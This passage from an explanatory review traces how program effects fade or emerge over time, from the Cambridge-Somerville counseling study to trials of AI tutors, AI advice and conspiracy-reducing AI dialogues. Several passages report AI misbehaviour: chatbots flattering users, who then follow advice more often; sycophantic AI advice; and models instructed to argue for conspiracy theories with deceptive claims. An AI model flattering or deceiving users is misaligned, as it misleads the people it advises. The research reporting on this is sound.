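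William and Joan McCord, who took over the study, reassessed the participants in 1956, when they were 22 to 30. By then 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of serious crimes, but the treated men had fewer convictions in total, 315 against 344. About 10 percent of the participants had become alcoholics, with no significant difference between the groups. An evaluator at either point would have called the program ineffective but harmless.

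### What the men's records showed in middle age

Joan McCord started a third follow-up in 1975. She and her team searched court, hospital, alcohol-treatment and death records, and sent questionnaires to the men they could find. By 1979 they had traced 98 percent of the 506 men. The table combines Gottfredson's summary of the first results with McCord's 1981 count of men with at least one seriously bad outcome, which she defined as a conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

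| Outcome | Treated men | Control men | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead by 1976 | 9.5% | 9.5% | Records |
| Mental hospital treatment, other than for alcoholism | 8.3% | 8.3% | Records |
| Two or more crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% | Records |
| White-collar or professional job | 29% | 43% | Questionnaires |
| At least one seriously bad outcome, by 1979 | 42% | 32% | Records |

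Equal numbers of men in each group had been convicted of a crime. Among the men who had died, the treated men were about six years younger at death on average, but there were only about 24 deaths in each group. Among the men in mental hospitals, the treated men had more serious diagnoses than the controls. On the questionnaires, treated men reported more alcoholism and more stress-related illness, although clinic records showed similar rates of treatment for alcoholism. The treated men may have been more willing to report such problems after years of confiding in a counselor.

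Gottfredson's account and the summary in McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) together name 15 comparisons. The treated men did worse on seven and about the same on eight. The full number of comparisons was larger, since Gottfredson refers to "a host of other outcomes" that showed no difference and names only four of them. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, a page by the team that now runs the project, confirms that the treated men did better on none.

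Seven bad results out of 15 are more than chance would normally produce. But some of them overlap, such as having a lower-status job and disliking it, and the treated boys started with a small disadvantage, which would also push many outcomes in the same direction. Their fathers were absent more often than the control boys' fathers (31 percent against 23) and less often held white-collar or professional jobs (10 percent against 15), although fewer were unemployed.

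McCord's combined measure avoids the problem of counting many tests, and its gap of 10 points has a standard error of about 4. She chose the measure after publishing the first results, however, so it isn't an independent check. The 1942 cut could also account for part of the gap. Suppose the counseling had no effect at all, 32 percent of the dropped controls came to a bad outcome, and the dropped treated boys, whom staff had picked because they were doing well, were half as likely to. The cut alone would then create a gap among the remaining men of

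72 × (32 − 16) ÷ 253 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

That is nearly half of what McCord found. If none of the dropped treated boys had had a bad outcome, the gap would be about 9 points. The 16 percent figure is a guess, and some pairs left for unrelated reasons. The evidence that the program failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

### Approval as a measure of success

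Of the 253 treated men, 113 returned a questionnaire, and two-thirds of those said the program had helped them. That is about 75 men, or 30 percent of the treated group. Some said it had kept them out of trouble. Men who remembered the program fondly may have been more likely to reply. Even so, most of those who replied reported a benefit that does not appear in any comparison with the control group.

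The men could not know how they would have turned out without a counselor, and just as many of the control men had avoided conviction. McCord concluded that the program had built rapport between social workers and boys. The men's approval was probably an accurate report of that relationship, which they experienced directly, but a poor measure of its effect on their lives.

Gottfredson's own research offers a partial parallel. PATHE, a program in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s, gave struggling students individual counseling and tutoring alongside changes to the whole school. Depending on the school, 62 to 94 percent of teachers said it had a positive effect on discipline. Gottfredson had randomly assigned 1,161 referred students to the individual services or to a control group, and in six of the seven schools the treated students had more behavior problems than the control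 group. Treated students also reported significantly more drug involvement. But the teachers were judging the whole program, and students overall in the participating high schools reported less delinquency after its first year, so the teachers may have been partly right. The individual services also had academic benefits. Among twelfth graders, 76 percent of those who received the services graduated, compared with 42 percent of those who did not.

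The Cambridge-Somerville study shows that participants can praise a program that did not benefit them as a group. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that satisfaction is a warning sign, because the harm appears in a comparison of whole groups, and the men who praised the program may not be the ones who did badly. The men were also looking back over three decades, whereas a user might rate AI advice a minute after reading it.

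### Why a counselor might do harm

If the harm was real, it needs an explanation. McCord offered four in 1978:

- The boys may have absorbed values from their counselors that clashed with those around them, and the conflict may later have made them ill.
- They may have come to depend on outside help and resented its loss when the program ended.
- The program may have raised hopes that their later lives did not meet.
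- Years of receiving services may have taught them to see themselves as people who need help.

McCord tested these explanations as far as her questionnaires allowed and found some support only for raised expectations. Treated men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. This support is weak because the treated men also had lower-status jobs, which could itself lower satisfaction, and the groups did not differ in general satisfaction with life. No one measured the boys' expectations or their dependence on counselors during the program.

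She later favored another explanation, which researchers call deviancy training. Boys brag to one another about breaking rules, and their peers' laughter or admiration encourages them to do it more. Most of the counseling was one to one, but summer camp put many boys together with little supervision. In 1999, McCord, Thomas Dishion and François Poulin compared the campers with their matched controls. Boys who had gone to camp once did no worse than their controls. Boys who had gone more than once were more likely than their controls to have a bad outcome, by a ratio of 10 to 1.

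The much greater harm among boys sent to camp more than once fits the theory, but counselors chose the campers after random assignment and may have sent the boys who worried them most. Matching does not solve this, because nobody identified the controls who would have been sent to camp twice. Gottfredson reports that 41 percent of the campers had been rated as likely delinquents beforehand, compared with 33 percent of the others. That gap was not statistically significant, but the 1999 article did not give the relevant figure, the one for boys sent more than once. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that selection might have biased the comparison. There is also no record of what the boys said to each other at camp.

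Evidence from other programs is mixed:

- In *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects Associated With Aggregating High-Risk Adolescents in Cognitive-Behavioral Preventive Interventions*, a trial that put high-risk teenagers together in groups led to more smoking and more delinquency over three years. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment.) The teenagers who had been least delinquent at the start were especially affected.
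- Gottfredson and her colleagues observed after-school programs and saw boys and girls rewarding each other's talk of misconduct, mostly during unstructured time. Closer adult supervision did not counteract it.
- Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, argue that treatment sessions matter less than the far more extensive influence of peers outside them. Their objection has less force against a camp, where boys live together all day.
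- PATHE's individual services went with more misbehavior in most schools, although they were not built around groups of peers. Peer influence may therefore not be the only way such help goes wrong.

Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, treats peer deviancy as the supported explanation for the harm in middle age. Peer deviancy is the best supported of the five explanations, but the camp comparison cannot separate the effect of camp from the counselors' reasons for sending a boy there.

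### Deaths up to the age of 90

Between 2016 and 2018, a team led by Brandon Welsh traced 488 of the 506 participants and found that 446 of those traced had died. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) compared deaths within the 235 pairs in which the team found both men. A relative risk above 1 means that the treated men fared worse.

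| Outcome | Treated men | Control men | Relative risk (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead by the end of 2017 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.11) |
| Died before 40 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.43) |
| Died of an unnatural cause | 9.9% | 7.1% | 1.19 (0.65 to 2.18) |

The percentages are out of all 253 men in each group, including the 13 controls and 5 treated men whom the team could not trace. None of the relative risks is statistically significant. The median age at death was 69 for the treated men and 70 for the controls. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harm seen in middle age did not persist, and suggest that the earlier difference in mortality may have been a one-off.

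The data are also compatible with a lasting harm. All three estimates are unfavorable to the program, and so is a fourth, in which the treated men's death rate over the whole period was 18 percent above the controls' (p = 0.09), with a range from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The team also did not repeat McCord's exact test, since she had found more deaths before 35 and their age cutoffs ran from 40 to 65. Only 32 men in both groups together died before 40, too few for any analysis to reveal much about early death. The later result mainly weakens the claim that counseling shortened the men's lives by a large amount.

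Nobody has yet made the same check for crime, the outcome the program was meant to change. *Criminal Offending and Mortality over the Full Life-Course* (2019), by Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman, found that persistent offenders died earlier, but it followed only the treated men, so it cannot show whether the program had an effect. In 2022 Welsh and colleagues wrote that they had begun to study offending into old age. They also plan to study the participants' children. Welsh's 2025 article still used the middle-age data for crime, so the finding on repeat offending rests on McCord's records of men in their forties.

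## AI tutoring and AI advice measured after the help ended

Joan McCord asked the Cambridge-Somerville men about their counselors three decades after the program ended, but researchers who test AI tutors and advisers usually stop measuring when the session ends. A few have tested people afterward without the AI, or followed up a week, a month or two months later. In some of these trials, help that looked good while people had it left them no better off, or worse. In others, most of the gain remained at the last measurement.

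### Practice and exam scores in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, report a randomized trial of two AI math tutors at a large high school in Turkey. They published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from grades 9 to 11, took part in four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. Together the sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help. Every session had the same three parts:

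1. A teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems with their class's kind of help.
3. They put away books and laptops and took an exam whose problems closely matched the practice ones.

Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its hidden instructions contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and window but different instructions. Teachers had written the correct solution to each problem into them, along with common mistakes and how to respond to them. The instructions also told the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

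The table shows scores out of 100, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +13.7 (3.1) | −5.4 (2.2) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +36.1 (3.2) | −0.4 (1.3) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.19 SD. The 95 percent range for the exam loss is about 1 to 10 points, so the harm is fairly certain, but its size is unclear. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but the results rule out an exam gain of more than about 2 points.

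This differs from the fade-out of preschool gains because the exam came minutes after the practice, so students had little time to forget. The practice scores included the chatbot's help, which students did not have on the exam. Someone choosing between GPT Base and textbooks by practice scores would have picked GPT Base, the worse option for learning.

Asking the students would not have corrected the mistake. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done significantly better on the exam.

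GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by doing their thinking for them. To tell which, the researchers gave GPT Base the students' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores sharply, but students did only slightly worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base had often got wrong. The researchers conclude that students used it as a "crutch."

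The study's estimates also give a rough idea of what a more accurate chatbot would do. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by about 36 points, as much as GPT Tutor did, and its estimated effect on the exam was −3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. An error-free GPT Base would therefore raise practice scores even more and might still lower exam scores, though the exam estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Those problems may also have been easier than the others.

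### Students who kept their gains

A college experiment with an ordinary chatbot had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which of two computer labs could use AI in each time slot. Students in those labs had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about 70 percent used it. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, 97 percent returned to take a ten-question test and write a new essay, also without AI. They had not known that a second test was coming.

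The table gives the gaps, in standard deviations, between students who could use AI and those who could not. The researchers also read the chat logs and sorted the users into types, and the lower rows give the gap between each type and the control group.

| | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students allowed AI | +0.28 | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
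| Used AI mainly for explanations | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Had AI do the work | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students could use AI for the first essay, so that column includes text the chatbot wrote. The others show what students could do alone.

The share of the test gain that lasted a week depends on the unit. In standard deviations, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21, so 75 percent of it lasted. In percentage points, it fell from 7.2 to 3.9, so 54 percent lasted. The two rates differ because scores are more spread out on a five-question test than on a ten-question one. Neither rate is precise, and the gain after a week is significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.068).

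The same-day gain is also less reliable because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more trustworthy.

The row for students who had AI do the work resembles the Turkish result. Their assisted work was impressive, but they showed no benefit from it a week later. However, that group was 9 percent of the users, or six or seven people, and they chose to work that way. They may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

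Better evidence comes from experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool and randomly steered some people toward using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, the steered group later scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on tests. In the fifth, a tutor built to guide students did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led people to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise exam scores. How people use AI seems to matter, but persuading them to use it well doesn't always work.

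The longest delayed test of AI tutoring among the 2026 trials came after four weeks, in *AI Cosmos* (2026). The trial compared three set-ups that used the same model: an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot with instructions to act as a teacher, and AI Cosmos, a learning environment run by AI agents. Its test statistics imply about 110 learners. Right after the lesson, the AI Cosmos group scored about 4.5 points higher than the ordinary chatbot group (p = 0.018). At four weeks, the learners who took the delayed test still scored well above their pre-lesson results, by 18.9 points with AI Cosmos, 16.8 with the teacher version and 14.7 with the ordinary chatbot, but the differences between the groups were no longer clear. Since every group used AI, the trial can't show whether the learners would have kept as much from a textbook.

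### Trials that stopped early, and a longer record

Most other recent tutoring trials have no delayed test. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on tutors built on large language models. They found that studies often judge the quality of the teaching but seldom measure learning, and that there is even less evidence on delayed retention. They think such tutors can help, depending on how the tutor teaches, how much effort students make and how researchers measure learning.

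Three trials show why the later measurements are missing:

- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in UK classrooms. Students corrected their misconceptions as well with LearnLM as with human tutors alone. The researchers used an online math platform that gave them results at once, and they say that measuring longer-term effects would require keeping each student on one kind of support for months.
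- *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance test. Its researchers measured only immediate gains, and did not include a group that practiced alone.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that students preparing for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16, scored 0.33 SD higher after revising with an AI platform called Medly than after their usual revision. Of 929 students who took the first test, 285 missed the second, and the control group lost more (33 percent against 28), so the groups may no longer have been comparable even at this first measurement.

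*StudentBench* adds that AI tutors can go out of date before a study of retention is ready to publish.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years, but it isn't a trial. It compared students' answers to math questions that AI can easily answer with their answers to questions it cannot, using supervised tests taken without AI. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25 percent on the questions AI can easily answer, relative to the others. If 60 of every 100 answers would otherwise have been right, about 53 would be right after that drop.

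The 95 percent range is wide, from 2 to 44 percent. The paper argues that the order of events supports a causal reading, since students practice with AI first and take the supervised test later. But the order would be the same if something else had changed how students learn the first kind of material, and the paper compares kinds of questions rather than students who did and did not use AI. The finding is consistent with the Turkish result but does not confirm it.

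### Following a chatbot's advice

Advice about a job or a marriage can't be scored with a test, as tutoring can, so the obvious early measures are whether people like the advice and whether they act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a randomized trial that recorded both and then asked participants about their well-being.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent answered a second survey.

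| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being right after the chat, compared with hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | n/a |
| Well-being two to three weeks later, compared with hobby chat | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | n/a |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and job satisfaction, and the ranges cover 95 percent. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the gap had closed and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Participants who had received personal advice were also no more likely to say it had made them feel better.

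Even when the researchers' automated graders rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60 percent of people said they had followed it. The share was 62 percent for the problems that people themselves had called most severe. In an exploratory analysis, people followed the advice more often when the model had flattered them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites evidence that AI advice is more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with and please the user) than advice from people. But it also describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so people do not follow advice blindly.

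Giving the model personal details about the user made a small difference. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. It also improved well-being at follow-up compared with advice that lacked those details, but not compared with the hobby chat.

Those who followed the advice ended up with higher well-being than those who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, so the difference doesn't prove that the adviser works. The researchers suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

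Participants in the trial reported their own behavior, and the 59.5 percent figure for the hobby group suggests that "following advice" included some very minor acts. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot compare talking to one with doing nothing. It tested a single conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies, 0.09 percent of the total, before anyone saw them.

Three weeks may also be too soon for the benefits of good advice to appear. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to retrain or leave a partner could be worse off at first, as can happen with job training. The trial gives good evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice, but much weaker evidence on whether doing so helps them.

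### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

The strongest case of an AI conversation with a lasting effect concerns beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the belief in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, and responded to the participant's evidence. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

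In the first experiment, the treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.3 points either way. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. In the second experiment, which used slightly different wording, the immediate effect was 12.3 points.

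Few of the programs in the earlier sections had a persistence rate near 100 percent. One difference is that the control group, unlike children who miss preschool, had no reason to catch up, because nobody was teaching them that their theory was wrong. Their belief barely moved.

The effect lasted, but it was partial. After the conversation, 27 percent of the treated participants had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so most still leaned toward their theory. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, said in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind such beliefs remain. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Two months without a relapse is some evidence against him, though the same needs could later lead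 people back to their old theory or to another one.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later tested what made the conversations work. They studied 2,193 people, using GPT-4 in one study and the newer GPT-5.2 in another. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. The drop in belief also remained when they measured belief differently, to check that the original method had not produced it. These studies measured belief right after the treatment, so there is no two-month result for the newer model.

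Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method on theories only days old. They recruited 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points compared with a control conversation. That was less than half the drop in the first 2024 experiment, perhaps because little was known yet about the attackers.

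The follow-ups asked about new events instead of the original ones, which is a harder test, since it requires the effect to carry over to another theory:

- Two months after the first Trump attempt, a gunman was found on Trump's property. Participants whom the AI had argued with earlier had about half the odds of the others of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people.
- About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning participants about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The difference was 0.46 points and indistinguishable from zero. Belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower, which was only just significant (p = 0.044).

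The researchers preregistered the analysis of the Michigan shooting but not the Trump study, so the null result on the shooting deserves more weight. They call the evidence for carry-over suggestive. The group has also tested the method on antisemitic theories, and Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that short conversations reduced those beliefs too.

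A lasting effect is good only if it moves people in the right direction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies of people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could raise belief as well as lower it. They then told participants if the model had deceived them and had it correct its false claims. This was ethical, but it means the studies cannot show how long an uncorrected false belief would have lasted.

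### Weeks against decades, and old models against new

The longest delay in any of these trials is two months, and all the cases in the earlier sections would have looked different at that point. Tennessee's pre-K deficit showed up on state tests after about four years, the earnings gain from Moving to Opportunity after more than a decade, and the harm from Cambridge-Somerville after some thirty years. If AI tutoring or advice had effects that took this long to appear, none of these trials could have detected them.

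The trials also gave people very little help, from eight minutes of conversation to four class sessions, compared with two years of preschool at Perry. An eight-minute conversation is unlikely to change anyone's earnings at 40, and finding no effect three weeks after one chat is weak evidence of what years of daily use would do.

AI help also doesn't have to end the way preschool does. A student who always has a chatbot at hand may never have to work without it, as the Turkish students did on their exam, and her practice score might be the more relevant measure. Bastani and colleagues argue, however, that people need the underlying skills to catch the AI's mistakes. That argument was strong for a model that got half the problems wrong, but it weakens as models improve, at least for school math. It still applies to advice, where users have no quick way to check an answer.

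The trials with delayed measurements used old models. The Turkish school used GPT-4, the first conspiracy study used GPT-4 Turbo, and the Middlebury and UK advice trials used GPT-4o, with the UK trial using a version released in May 2024. Whether results carry over to newer models probably depends on the kind of result. *Just the Facts* suggests that persuasion by evidence carries over, at least in the short run. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between model versions. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the meta-analysis discussed ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 and suggests that the learning tasks rarely needed the stronger model.

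Both tutors in Turkey ran on GPT-4, so the choice between giving hints and giving answers mattered more there than the model did. Designers make that choice again with each product, partly through how they grade the model in training. A better model could more reliably follow an instruction to hold back answers, or it could write a whole assignment so well that students have less reason to do any of it.

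Head Start's researchers faced the problem that the program and the children's alternatives to it changed over the decades. Longer AI trials would face the same problem much sooner. The Turkish students will reach 25 in the early 2030s, and linking them to earnings records then would show the effects of a tutor built on a model released in 2023.

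## How common fade-out and late effects are, and what causes them

The Turkish students' earnings records are years away, so other trials are the best guide to whether an early effect will last. The programs in the earlier sections can't show what usually happens, because several became famous for unusual results. Two meta-analyses cover a wider range. In one, the average effect of 87 programs fell by about a third within a year and by about three-quarters within two. In the other, 29 programs followed into adulthood had an average adult effect of about 0.04 SD, and a program's early gains only weakly predicted its adult ones.

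### How fast effects shrink

Watts and colleagues took their trials from eight earlier meta-analyses, on topics from phonics lessons to preventing drug use. They kept only randomized trials that measured the same children again at least six months after the program. That left 69 studies, with 87 comparisons of a program with a control group. The children ranged from newborns to 14-year-olds, and the average program lasted about seven months.

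| Time since the program ended | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 SD |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.21 SD |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.07 SD |
| 2 to 3 years | 0.08 SD |
| 3 to 4 years | 0.10 SD |
| More than 4 years | 0.14 SD |

The rise in the last rows is not a sleeper effect. Few trials ran that long, those that did had started with larger effects, and none of the averages after two years is significant at the 5 percent level. A second statistical method, which accounts for overlap between outcomes from the same study, gives 0.26, 0.15 and 0.09 SD for the first three rows. Effects clearly shrink under both methods, but the share lost by the second year is uncertain.

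### A rule for forecasting

The averages in the table mix outcomes that researchers followed for different lengths of time. For a fairer comparison, Watts and colleagues paired each effect at the end of a program with the effect on the same test 6 to 12 months later. They then fitted a line through the 431 pairs:

effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.46 × effect at the end + 0.06

For programs that end with effects of 0.30 and 0.15 SD, the rule gives

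0.46 × 0.30 + 0.06 ≈ 0.20 SD

0.46 × 0.15 + 0.06 ≈ 0.13 SD

The 0.46 means that if one program ends 0.10 SD ahead of another, its expected lead a year later is about 0.05 SD. It is not the share of its effect that a typical program keeps, since the larger effect keeps 66 percent and the smaller one 86 percent. Programs with small effects look more durable under this rule, but Watts and colleagues warn against attributing this to the programs' content. If the same programs had produced larger effects, more of the effect would probably have faded.

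The 0.06 is the effect expected a year later from a program that showed none at its end. If the rule held exactly, any effect below about 0.11 SD would grow. Watts and colleagues suggest that programs also work in ways the first test misses. Chance could produce the same pattern, because programs that show no effect at their end had, on average, slightly unlucky results, and their next results will tend to be better. Watts and colleagues also suspect that part of the 0.06 comes from quirks of individual studies and may not reappear in a new setting. Their quick version of the rule halves the end effect, so 0.30 SD becomes 0.15 instead of 0.20.

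Either version is only a rough guide, because programs differ. The 0.46 has a standard deviation of 0.24 across studies, so a program with an effect of 0.30 SD when it ends could easily have an effect of 0.13 or 0.27 SD a year later.

A study of a single curriculum gave a similar result. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics Curriculum Intervention* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials of Building Blocks, the preschool math program whose early lead was almost gone by fourth grade, from Boston, Buffalo, New York City, San Diego and Tennessee. The researchers divided the 3,381 children into 41 groups of schools, based on the groups within which the original trials had randomized, and treated each group as a small experiment. The average effect was 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later, when it was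 no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A line predicting each group's later effect from its earlier one had a multiplier of 0.40 (standard error 0.13) and a constant close to zero.

This suggests that effects shrink in proportion to their size, not by a fixed amount. If every program lost 0.25 SD a year, participants in one that ended with an effect of 0.20 SD would be behind the control group a year later. In the trials of Building Blocks, effects also moved back toward zero in the few groups where the control children were ahead after preschool. The estimate is less certain than its standard error implies because the 41 groups come from only five places, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for that.

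### Which programs last longer

A funder choosing between two programs with the same early effect wants to know which program's effect will last. Watts and colleagues tested 12 features that researchers often mention, including the children's age, the length of the program, and whether it involved parents or added time to the school day. None of the groups they formed kept its whole effect, and the multiplier ranged from 0.15 to 0.56.

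Two program features may have made a difference. The multiplier was 0.56 for programs that started after age seven and 0.33 for those that started earlier (p = 0.03). It was 0.49 for programs that concentrated on either academic or social skills and 0.15 for those that targeted both (p = 0.05). With 12 tests, however, a cautious threshold is about 0.004 (0.05 ÷ 12), and both p-values are well above it. The age difference was also reversed in the smaller set of outcomes measured one to two years later. Longer programs did no better than shorter ones.

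Watts and colleagues also found that 37 of the 199 effects above 0.20 SD, or 19 percent, had not shrunk a year later, and they could find no pattern among the 37. If the true effects had all held steady and only chance had moved the measurements, roughly half should have stayed the same or grown. The 37 may therefore include some effects that lasted and some that only seemed to because of chance in the later measurement.

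These tests were crude. The researchers reduced each feature to a yes or no, and too few studies reported the children's background for them to test whether poverty matters. Only 5 percent of the outcomes came from programs that added school time. Design may therefore still matter, but the analysis does show that nobody can yet use a program's description and first results to say with confidence that its effect will last.

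The kind of skill a program teaches also seems to matter less for fade-out than many researchers expected. Children master some skills completely, such as naming letters, while others, such as vocabulary, can grow for life. Gains in the open-ended skills were expected to last longer, because the control group can't catch up by reaching a ceiling. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, using 223 effects, 91 percent of them on reading and language. Gains in open-ended skills lasted no longer, and in some versions of the analysis they faded slightly faster. A 2021 meta-analysis of family literacy programs, which Rosengarten and colleagues describe, found that effects on letter and sound skills fell from 0.48 to 0.22 SD, while effects on comprehension fell from 0.51 to 0.09 SD.

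### How much remains in adulthood

Hart and colleagues collected the US trials that had measured a program's effects both when it ended and after participants turned 18. Their 2025 draft, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 29 programs that began between 1963 and 2013. These include Perry, Abecedarian, Project STAR, home visits by nurses, charter middle schools and drug-prevention courses for teenagers. On average, researchers measured the adult outcomes 14 years after the program. The team gathered 497 adult effects, including many that the original researchers had reported in tables but not discussed.

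| | End of program | 6 to 12 months later | 1 to 2 years later | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged within each program first | 0.14 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Every outcome entered separately | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.11 SD |

The adult effects in both rows are positive and statistically significant, but small. In these studies, 0.05 SD corresponds to about 3 percentage points of college enrollment, so 0.04 SD is a little over 2 points. An effect that size could justify a cheap program but not an expensive one, unless it is on an outcome where improvement has unusually large benefits, such as serious crime.

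In the row that averages within each program, the effect falls by half in the first year and is about as large in adulthood as it was a year or two after the program. Neither row shows effects disappearing and then returning. The typical path is therefore partial fade-out, after which a small effect remains, and the adult benefit seems surprising mainly to someone who assumed the effect had faded to zero.

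To see whether early gains predict adult effects, Hart and colleagues fitted another line, with one point for each program:

average adult effect = 0.13 × average effect at the end + 0.03

A program with an effect of 0.15 SD when it ends has an expected adult effect of about 0.05 SD, and one with an effect of 0.30 SD has an expected adult effect of about 0.07 SD, so doubling the early gain adds only 0.02 SD. This weak link is also uncertain (slope 0.13, p = 0.30). The slope falls to 0.04 without Perry, which had both the largest early effect and the largest adult effect, and rises to 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school program that prepares middle school pupils for competitive high schools. The slope was steeper for high school graduation alone, at 0.36, but only 12 programs had measured graduation and the estimate isn't significant at the 5 percent level.

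Effects measured one to two years after a program seemed to predict adult effects much better. The multiplier was 0.94 across 13 programs, but 0.71 for eight programs with matched measures. Results for the 6-to-12-month point ranged from about zero to 0.27. This appears to conflict with Project STAR, in which test scores after one year and after four greatly understated the later gain in earnings, possibly because Hart and colleagues averaged all outcomes measured at that point, including behavior, while the STAR comparison used only test scores.

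### Catching up or forgetting

The gap between children in a program and a control group can close because the program children lose what they learned or because the control children learn faster. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, looked for signs of each in 677 effects on standardized math and reading tests, taken from 42 studies of school programs for pupils at risk of doing badly. They found evidence against forgetting, since children in the programs kept improving afterward, though more slowly than the control group.

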